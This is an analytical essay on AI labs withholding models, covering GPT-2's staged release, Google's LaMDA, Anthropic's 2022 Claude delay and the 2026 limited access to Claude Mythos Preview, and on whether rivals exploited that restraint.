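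The students relied heavily on published work. They adapted Grover's code, kept most of its settings, and used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. They reconstructed the dataset from OpenAI's description, starting with web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Grover's developers had held back their largest model but published the code, which made it easier to copy the model that OpenAI was holding back. A developer that withholds weights but publishes its methods may gain less time than it expects, especially if another group supplies the missing parts.

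Gokaslan and colleagues gave two main reasons for publishing their model. OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate, and they wanted to show that it was not. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They saw little additional danger in the release because many others could do the same work.

Most of the groups that could have published chose not to, but one release was enough to undo their restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The Brown team may still have been right, because with hindsight its low estimate of the danger fits the evidence from 2019 better than the fears in OpenAI's announcement.

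Other developers soon built larger models. By August, NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's. In September, Salesforce released in full a model with 1.63 billion parameters, presented in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). Users could specify the style and subject of its text, control that Zellers thought propagandists would need and that GPT-2 mostly lacked.

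OpenAI nevertheless waited until November to release its own full model. It acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its staged release plan in order to give the field a complete test case. By then the delay could hardly have prevented misuse, and its remaining value was as a demonstration.

### The argument over publication

Debate over the decision began within days. On February 15, the fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's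 *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that developers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

Many critics thought the model was too easy to replicate for the delay to matter. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful for this reason, though it might set a useful precedent. Zellers estimated that training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, and pointed out that a serious adversary could afford a much bigger model. These are good arguments that the delay would not stop a government or a well-funded propagandist. They are weaker for casual misuse, because a spammer who would download a free model might not spend months building one. Leahy's attempt to replicate the model also failed even though, by his account, he had at least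 as much computing hardware as OpenAI, which shows that replication took more than money.

The critics' most substantive objection was that secrecy hurt defenders. Zellers and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that without access to generators, people would have "little recourse" against attacks. Their model, Grover, detected its own articles with 92–97% accuracy, and it identified GPT-2's news articles 96% of the time without having trained on them. Cohen made the same argument and said withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

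OpenAI's experience supports only part of this. The company found that detectors were more accurate when trained on text from larger models, so defenders did need output from the full GPT-2, but not necessarily its weights. OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, a separate language model, on GPT-2's output, samples of which had been public since May. Researchers without the weights were at a greater disadvantage in studying attackers who fine-tuned the model, because they could not fine-tune it themselves. OpenAI had given that work to only a few chosen partners.

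Others suspected OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital rights group EFF criticized it for giving a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research. VentureBeat reported in August that some critics called the approach a publicity stunt, and noted that OpenAI had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, so he was not dismissing the method.

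The publicity does not show that OpenAI's stated fear was false. OpenAI wanted a public discussion of publication norms, which required publicity. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

The Partnership on AI, an industry and research association to which OpenAI belonged, held a dinner to discuss the subject in March and began a project with OpenAI on publication norms in June. Peter Eckersley, its research director, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Zellers disliked having invented Grover's release rules on his own, since the next group could choose different ones, and he suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to release a model. The 2019 releases did not lead to a binding rule of this kind.

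### Who gained from the delay

If any rival gained from OpenAI's restraint, it was the Brown team, though only in a narrow sense. The team replicated GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it, and two students received attention they would not have had for copying a public model. But they gave the model away, sold nothing, and gained no lead over OpenAI, which already had the same capability. Their release mainly ended the delay early for everyone else.

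Salesforce published a model larger than GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full version, but the model would still have been larger if OpenAI had released everything in February. Its developers cited GPT-2 among the recent advances that inspired them and trained partly on an open reconstruction of OpenAI's dataset, so they seem to have benefited more from what OpenAI disclosed than from what it withheld. NVIDIA's model was so much larger than GPT-2 that a six-month wait for GPT-2's weights probably did not determine whether NVIDIA built it. No public account shows that either company sped up its work because OpenAI was holding back.

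There is no sign that any group lowered its safeguards in response, and at least the Grover team became more careful. This is a better outcome than the race models predict, but the groups also had little incentive to lower their safeguards. None of them was competing for customers with a GPT-2 product, and a group that kept its largest model private for a few months lost little. Microsoft's investment during the same period suggests that the delay did not seriously damage OpenAI's prospects. The clearest losers were researchers outside the partnerships, who had to wait for the full model or spend time and computing power rebuilding it.

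## Google's decision not to release LaMDA

Google had more at stake with LaMDA than OpenAI had with GPT-2, because LaMDA was a chatbot that could have become a product. Google had it working internally well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but executives repeatedly refused to release it to the public. The two researchers who had pushed for a release left to start their own company, and OpenAI released a public chatbot before Google did. This resembles what race models predict, but Google held back for mixed reasons, and there is little evidence that OpenAI acted because of Google's restraint.

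### From Meena to LaMDA

The chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube who wanted it to imitate human conversation more closely than earlier programs had. Google first described it publicly in a 2020 research paper, calling it Meena. The team wanted to release Meena, if only in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Chief executive Sundar Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after employees protested a military contract.

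Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. AIwire (2023) put its size at 137 billion parameters, about 90 times the size of the full GPT-2. In May 2021, Pichai presented it at Google's annual conference with two prerecorded conversations, in which it answered questions as Pluto and as a paper airplane.

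De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to build the technology into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives did not release a public demonstration. Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said the company decided against it after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with the chatbot and said his concerns had no merit.

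That August, Google let members of the public try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* noted that they could use it only in a set of structured scenarios. LaMDA was therefore already publicly known when ChatGPT appeared, but Google was withholding a version that people could talk to about anything.

### ChatGPT and the "code red"

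OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and let anyone sign up to use it for free, according to Fortune. It passed one million users within days. At a Google staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, "considering we’ve had Lamda for a while". Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google, according to Newsio (2022). They said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

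Google was already changing course. Pichai declared a "code red" and asked founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, to review the company's AI strategy. An internal slide presentation listed plans for more than 20 new products and a version of search with chatbot features in 2023, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

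The slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot. In other products, Google would only try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

On February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. "Trusted testers" would use it first, and Google planned to open it to the public within weeks (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Google said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

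In race models, the risk is that a rival may lower its safeguards while another developer holds back. In this case, Google had held back for about three years, then relaxed its own standards because a rival released first. It did so within weeks once waiting put it at a disadvantage.

### Safety, reputation or advertising

Google's executives have mostly said that LaMDA was not good enough. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google had not yet fully trained a version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further. Accuracy was also a problem, and some tools built on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google*, Dean told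 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a search company ideally wants the right answer every time, and that these models were far from that standard.

The safety argument predates ChatGPT's success. Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager of Google's chatbot, worked on it until 2020 and is the source for the report that the company's leaders rejected Meena's release on safety and fairness grounds. Still, executives have an obvious interest in attributing a missed opportunity to high standards.

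People who saw LaMDA disagree about how ready it was. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI business, called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. Pichai described it as an early version of ChatGPT. Both could be fair. Dean recalled that many employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but a chatbot that entertained forgiving colleagues could still have embarrassed Google once strangers tried to provoke it.

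In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and had to withdraw it after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. According to Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade said that Tay's failure and concerns about public relations were the main obstacles to releasing LaMDA, and that PR was "always top of mind for leaders". He thought OpenAI cared far less about bad publicity and was willing to release a model and then improve it with its users.

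The worry about embarrassment was realistic. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of chats with its new Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing conversations. Microsoft's and Google's first previews of their chatbots also contained factual errors. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported that by March employees were questioning Pichai about Bard, and the product's head was telling them that it was "not search".

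The evidence that Google was protecting its advertising business is weaker. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on links. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called this a real dilemma for Google. Suleyman recalled that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics", who warned that LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. But Suleyman was working for a competitor when he said this, and he did not say which objection mattered most to the decision-makers.

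Current and former employees told reporters that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising. The executives may have expected chatbots to replace searches, or they may only have feared that a scandal would drive away users and advertisers. The first explanation fits poorly with Google's refusal to allow even a small release of Meena, which could hardly have reduced searches by much.

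Google's quick reversal does not settle the question, because ChatGPT weakened all three reasons for waiting. LaMDA probably did not become much safer in two months, but keeping it private protected fewer people once they could use a similar chatbot elsewhere. The reputational risk also fell. TheWrap's column had predicted that ChatGPT would draw criticism away from Google and teach people to be skeptical of chatbots. If a rival was going to take searches from Google anyway, Google had less to gain by holding back its own product. The reversal does suggest that Google had no standard of accuracy that it would have kept regardless of what its competitors did.

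Reputation is the best supported of the three reasons. Pichai and Dean gave it at the time, Nemade confirmed it after leaving, and it explains why Google refused even small demonstrations. It also explains how two companies could agree about the dangers of similar technology but make different decisions about releasing it. A start-up with few customers risked much less by releasing a flawed chatbot than a company whose main product depended on people trusting its answers.

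Google's leaders have since also said that they underestimated the technology. Dean said they did not appreciate how useful chatbots could be for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as writing a note to a vet or summarizing a text. Pichai thought Google may have missed a signal from computer programming, where progress between successive models was easier to see. He said OpenAI was lucky to see that progress through its work with the software platform GitHub. To the extent that Google failed to see LaMDA's value, it was misjudging the market rather than exercising restraint.

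### The researchers who left

De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release their chatbot to the public. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies that November. Shazeer later said they had decided "we’d probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Their service, Character.AI, opened in 2022 and lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates.

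Character.AI is a clearer case of exploitation than ChatGPT. Two of Google's leading researchers left to start the competing company because Google would not release their work, and they gave that as the reason. The usual race models would not account for this, because they treat each company's abilities as fixed and leave out the possibility that its staff will leave and become rivals.

Suleyman said he was frustrated by Google's failure to launch LaMDA. He left and co-founded Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 specialized AI chips.

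Google rehired Shazeer in 2024 through a deal with Character.AI, and he became one of the three leaders of Gemini, the family of models that succeeded LaMDA. But he was away when ChatGPT launched and during the first year of Google's effort to catch up. LaMDA may not have been the only reason he left, since he had left Google once before and returned in 2012.

Google's caution did not win over its internal critics either. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said that Google fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA and complained about how the company had handled the paper. Google denied firing her and said that the research was not rigorous enough. Google seems to have gained little of the recruiting advantage that Amodei attributes to Anthropic's responsible practices, perhaps because it was publicly arguing with its own safety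 critics.

### Whether OpenAI took advantage

OpenAI almost certainly knew about LaMDA, which Google had demonstrated on stage and Lemoine had made famous. Business Insider, citing The Information, reported that at least five former Google researchers were instrumental in getting ChatGPT ready to launch. They might have known how capable LaMDA was or why executives would not release it, but no public account shows that they shared this with OpenAI or that it affected the launch.

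OpenAI does not seem to have seen ChatGPT as a chance to overtake Google. Weeks before the launch, its executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release the chatbot. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* that some were unsure it was the right thing to do or "something worth our time". The investor Elad Gil, who had spoken to people who worked on ChatGPT, remembered the launch as "a little bit of a buried" one. These recollections are from OpenAI's side, but people who saw a rare opening would probably have had fewer doubts about whether it was worth their time.

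There is therefore no good evidence that OpenAI changed its plans because Google was holding back. But OpenAI probably still benefited from Google's restraint. If Google had released a capable chatbot in 2021 or early 2022, ChatGPT would have been less of a novelty and might have attracted fewer users. Anthropic was also holding back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, so ChatGPT faced unusually little competition. OpenAI's success helped it get a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in January 2023, which it could spend on developing better models.

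No one can measure how much of this OpenAI owed to Google's restraint, because an earlier release might have gone badly. A scandal like Tay's could have made every company more cautious, or OpenAI could have learned from Google's mistakes. OpenAI certainly gained from Google's openness, since Google published the Transformer design in 2017 and OpenAI built its models on it. Some people who saw its potential had also moved from Google to OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, whom Brin credited with part of the insight.

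ChatGPT's effect on Google is easier to see, since Nemade's and Pichai's accounts both imply that it hastened Google's own release. Nemade was convinced that Google would have kept withholding its chatbot if OpenAI had not pressured it into a release. Pichai seemed to suggest that without ChatGPT, Google would have shipped a similar product about nine months later. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, gave his account some support when she said that Google had been demonstrating search products with AI-generated answers internally since early 2022.

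### What Google's leaders concluded

Brin has been the bluntest, saying at Stanford in December 2025 that Google "for sure messed up" because it invested too little in computing and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight" (Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). Google lost the chance to be first by holding back a chatbot, but underinvestment also slowed the development of its models. These were separate mistakes, since Google could have spent more on computing without releasing anything.

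Dean was less critical. Asked why competitors had been ahead for a while, he said that Google's path was "not a bad path to have taken". On whether Google would have liked to release a chatbot earlier, he said "Maybe."

Pichai disputed the common view that Google failed to use the Transformer after inventing it. He said Google had used it in search almost immediately, with some of the biggest improvements in quality of that period. He regarded ChatGPT as the kind of surprise that consumer internet companies should expect. For example, Google had its own video service when YouTube appeared, and responded by buying YouTube. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented his remarks as a defense of waiting until the technology met Google's standards, but he also acknowledged that Google had fallen behind on the most advanced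 language models and "had to execute better".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has focused more on what happened to the industry. He told the YouTuber Cleo Abram that everyone was now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race". Yet he has also welcomed Brin's return to hands-on work at Google, which had been the slowest company to release a chatbot but by February 2026 saw its speed as a strength. That month, Fortune (2026) described Brin's involvement as part of a return to a "shipping culture".

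### Google's recovery

Google took about two years to regain a leading position. In early 2025, Patel noted that its Gemini 2 model led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Convincing investors took longer. John Collison, who hosts Cheeky Pint, recalled that in the spring and summer of 2025 many still thought AI would destroy Google's search business. By December 2025, Google was worth about $4 trillion. In October 2026, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users.

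Google's progress has not been steady. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models were again behind the best American ones in intelligence and coding, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June release date. Google has since released Gemini 4. A delay in 2026 is hard to attribute to the decision to withhold LaMDA. Google's recovery does not show that the decision was wise either, because the company might be further ahead today if it had released a chatbot in 2021.

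Google's recovery shows that a company can miss the first chance to release a product and still catch up, at least if it has Google's resources. Google had been making its own AI chips for about a decade and already had large data centers. It could put new models into products that billions of people used, and it increased its annual capital spending from about $30 billion to about $180 billion. Pichai said that Google "had all the capabilities internally" even when its models were behind.

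Inflection had no such reserves. Suleyman said that ChatGPT was already popular by the time Inflection released its chatbot, so "all bets were off." Microsoft hired him away in early 2024.

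## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic had much less to lose than Google. Former OpenAI employees had founded it the year before, it had about 50 staff, and few people outside the industry had heard of it. By its own account, it had a working chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and kept it private partly to avoid starting a race. Anthropic says it worried about how competitors would react, whereas Google had mostly worried about its own reputation, so Anthropic's decision is a more direct test of the race models than Google's handling of LaMDA.

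### What Anthropic had, and when

The fullest account is Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, based on three days at the company's headquarters in 2024 and interviews with Dario Amodei and nine senior employees. Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and it was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT "some three months later", on November 30, so the decision came around the end of August.

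Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, has described a version that friends and family used in Slack. It may predate the one in Perrigo's account, in which case Anthropic had a usable version before the end of the summer.

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put the delay at "roughly six months". This is compatible with Perrigo's three months, because Anthropic held Claude back for about three months before ChatGPT appeared and for more than three months afterwards, until it launched Claude in March 2023. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that by March a handful of partners had already been testing Claude for months, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, the question-and-answer site Quora and Notion, which makes software for organizing work.

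Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own people, and Amodei gave his accounts after ChatGPT had become famous. The partners' tests are the best outside check. They make it credible that Anthropic had a working chatbot by the end of 2022, but they do not show how good it was in August or why the company kept it private.

### The reasons for waiting

Amodei gave his most detailed explanation on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Singh described the same worry among employees in 2022, who thought that once the public saw Claude, other labs would rush to release their own chatbots, and the second or third might get little testing.

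In the CFR interview, Amodei had also said that Anthropic held Claude back because the technology was so new that the company was not sure of the model's "safety properties". That doubt would be a reason to wait even without competitors, whereas fear of a race is a reason to wait only until somebody else starts one. Amodei recalled that after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun anyway and that it was free to release Claude.

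But Anthropic then took more than three months after ChatGPT's launch to release Claude, while Google, a far larger and more cautious company, announced Bard after only 68 days. Fear of starting a race cannot explain this second half of the delay. The cause may have been unfinished safety testing or something more ordinary.

One possible explanation for the decision is that Claude was not yet a product. Friends could talk to it in Slack, but a public release would have required a website, accounts, protection against abuse and enough computing capacity. Capacity could have been a serious obstacle. Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to New York Times figures that Willison quoted. That many users would have been about 600,000 for each Anthropic employee. Still, Anthropic could have limited sign-ups, and even a small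 public release would have shown other labs what was possible.

A lack of money is a less convincing explanation for the original decision. In April 2022 Anthropic had raised $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT's launch, so Anthropic could no longer turn to its most prominent backer for more money. This might have slowed the launch of Claude over the winter, but it cannot have influenced a decision made in August.

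The stated fear of a race is plausible, and none of these explanations rules it out. Amodei has also been fairly modest about the decision. He told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but said it was "not totally clear-cut". However, Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. That sign is more convincing the more Anthropic sacrificed, so the company has a reason to emphasize how much it gave up.

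### Whether the world gained a few months

In the February 2026 podcast, Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". It gained at most about three, because the race began on November 30 even though Claude was not public. Holding Claude back until March did not delay the race any further.

Even a gain of three months assumes that Anthropic could have released Claude as soon as it made its decision. If it had needed two months to prepare, Claude would have come out at the end of October and the gain would be one month. If it had needed as long as it took after ChatGPT's launch, Claude would have come out in December and the gain would be zero. Anthropic might have worked faster if it had been trying to be first, and ChatGPT's success showed that the public would accept a rough product. A gain of one to three months is therefore possible but not well established.

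It is also uncertain whether releasing Claude would have started a race. ChatGPT alarmed Google because millions of people began using it within weeks. If Anthropic had offered Claude to a few thousand people on a waiting list, competitors would have noticed but might not have reorganized their companies around it.

The value of the extra months depends on how AI developers used them. Anthropic continued its safety testing, and it already had a team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A few more months of such work before commercial pressure arrived would have been useful, though Anthropic has not identified a result that depended on them. Other companies did not know that Anthropic was giving them time, so they had no reason to use it for safety work. The delay in the public race also did not stop them from training better models.

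Waiting also had a downside for safety. Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT "woke regulators up" to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei testified about them to US senators in July 2023. If Claude had caused a similar sensation in September 2022, governments might have started paying attention about three months earlier. The delay gave everyone more time before the race, but most of the people who could have prepared for it got their first warning when it started.

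### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

All these estimates assume that OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT on the same day whatever Anthropic did, which may be wrong. According to Willison's summary of a New York Times article from early 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly "to avoid being upstaged by other companies". Willison did not name the companies, but Google was an obvious candidate because it had already shown LaMDA in public.

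This is reasonably good evidence about OpenAI's motive, because the newspaper reported it within months of the launch. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, later recalled that some executives doubted whether ChatGPT was worth their time, which fits awkwardly with the newspaper's account. But both could be true, since a company that was worried about being second and unsure of its product might well release it quickly and with little publicity.

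A more specific rumor among people who follow AI safety was that OpenAI employees had heard about Claude or seen a demonstration, and that this was a large part of why OpenAI developed ChatGPT. One person who considered this the best explanation gave it only about a 30% chance of being right. It is easy to believe that OpenAI employees knew about Claude, because Anthropic's founders had recently worked at OpenAI and Anthropic had let friends and family use the model. There is much less reason to believe that this knowledge led to ChatGPT.

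Amodei has made one remark that might bear on the rumor. He said Anthropic and "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were in 2022. He probably meant that those companies had strong models of their own, but he could have meant that they knew about Claude.

If the rumor is true, OpenAI hurried because it had heard about Anthropic's model but not about the decision to withhold it, and so thought a chatbot release was coming soon. The damage would have come from this incomplete information, not from OpenAI exploiting Anthropic's restraint in the usual sense.

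Suppose that Anthropic could have released Claude at the start of September 2022 and that OpenAI had planned to launch a chatbot at the start of February 2023, but launched at the end of November instead because of news about Claude. Anthropic's restraint would then have delayed the race by almost three months, compared with five months under perfect secrecy. In this example, withholding Claude still helped, but OpenAI moved faster because Anthropic had trained Claude and let the news out.

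Anthropic could have avoided the misunderstanding by announcing that it was withholding Claude, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. But every other lab would then have learned that a much better chatbot was possible, and OpenAI would still have had to worry about Google. The race models contain the same trade-off.

Amodei told Perrigo that his decision resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. In a true prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI would have done better by releasing ChatGPT even if it had known that everyone else was waiting. The New York Times report suggests a situation closer to Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly because it expected others to release their own chatbots, it might have waited longer had it trusted them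 to wait. However, OpenAI may have had other reasons to launch, and nobody can say how long it would have waited.

### Whether Anthropic gave up the consumer market

Amodei was more definite about the cost of delaying Claude's release than about the benefit. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said, "We probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that." Perrigo wrote that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gave no calculation.

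Claude might have become the best-known chatbot if Anthropic, then a start-up with 50 employees, had released it a few months before ChatGPT. OpenAI was not widely known when it launched ChatGPT, so a chatbot did not need a famous maker to become popular. ChatGPT came out only about three and a half months before Claude, and that was enough to give it a lead that has lasted for years.

If Anthropic had released Claude first, it would have had trouble keeping its lead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, so Claude would have had the market to itself for three months at most. OpenAI also had Microsoft's money and computing power behind it, whereas Anthropic might have had to turn away new users if Claude had become popular, just as ChatGPT became available.

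Claude's small market share today is weak evidence for Amodei's claim. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. Google was also late, yet Gemini has about four times as many weekly users as Claude in this forecast. Unlike Anthropic, Google could promote its chatbot to existing users of its other products. Anthropic also chose to focus on coding and business customers, who provide 80% of its business, and declined to build image generators, AI browsers or shopping tools.

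The consumer market also did not close for good in 2022. Battelle (2026), in *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?*, noted that Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, and thought Anthropic might have a chance to become a major consumer platform. Downloads during a news story do not always lead to lasting use, and EMARKETER's low forecast came after this surge.

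By not releasing Claude in 2022, Anthropic probably gave up a real chance of leading the consumer market, though it had no lead yet and probably would not have kept one. OpenAI gained whatever users and attention Claude would have taken from it.

### Anthropic's later success

By 2026 Anthropic no longer appeared to have missed its opportunity. Fortune (2026) reported that its revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and that a funding round valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time. In November it listed on the stock market at $83 a share, and Singh described it as a $1.5 trillion company.

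The delay may even have contributed to Anthropic's lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed that lead largely to the company's early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. In Singh's account, that focus was partly a response to ChatGPT. The public already had a chatbot, so Anthropic put Claude into products that people were using at work, such as Notion, whose users did not have to choose a chatbot.

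The delay may still have cost Anthropic money. After an earlier public launch, it could still have sold Claude to businesses, and it would have had more attention from investors when it was small and needed money most. If Anthropic had released Claude in the fall of 2022, it might be worth more today, or it might have damaged its reputation with a chatbot it could neither control nor keep running. Its valuation of $1.5 trillion does not show whether the delay cost it money, because even a loss of $10 billion would be less than 1% of that amount.

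Anthropic's success was also far from certain for some time after the delay. In 2024 Amodei expected the cost of training a leading model to reach about $1 billion that year, and Perrigo thought the next generation might cost $10 billion. It was unclear where Anthropic would find the money, but by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Anthropic had failed, people might now cite the delay as proof that a start-up that holds back will fail.

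Amodei said in the CFR interview that the delay "set the culture of the company". Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says that as a public benefit corporation, the company has to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded from the filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow AI development unilaterally.

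## Limited access to Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic had held Claude back in 2022 without announcing it, but this time rivals knew what the company had and why it was holding back, as they had when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Unlike GPT-2, Mythos Preview was a model businesses would have paid for, and OpenAI was about to launch a strong competitor.

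### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the decision on April 7, along with a program of the same name for sharing the model. Eleven outside organizations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

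Anthropic believed that models like Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

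The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

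Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It released the first of these, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity and biology, and that it cost $10 per million input tokens. For most uses, Anthropic therefore delayed public access to this level of capability by about two months, during which it could still use Mythos Preview itself.

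### What OpenAI did in the meantime

OpenAI first acted a week after Anthropic's announcement, saying in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand a program for verified security workers to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who passed the strictest checks could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI also objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads as a criticism of Anthropic's approach.

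The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber a direct response to Project Glasswing. The timing fits, but OpenAI had started the program in February and was preparing for stronger models of its own. Work on GPT-5.4-Cyber had probably begun before Project Glasswing, since a week is very little time to train, test and launch a model.

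OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at the simulated corporate attack, one fewer than Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter exercises. Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but on this evidence OpenAI needed about two weeks.

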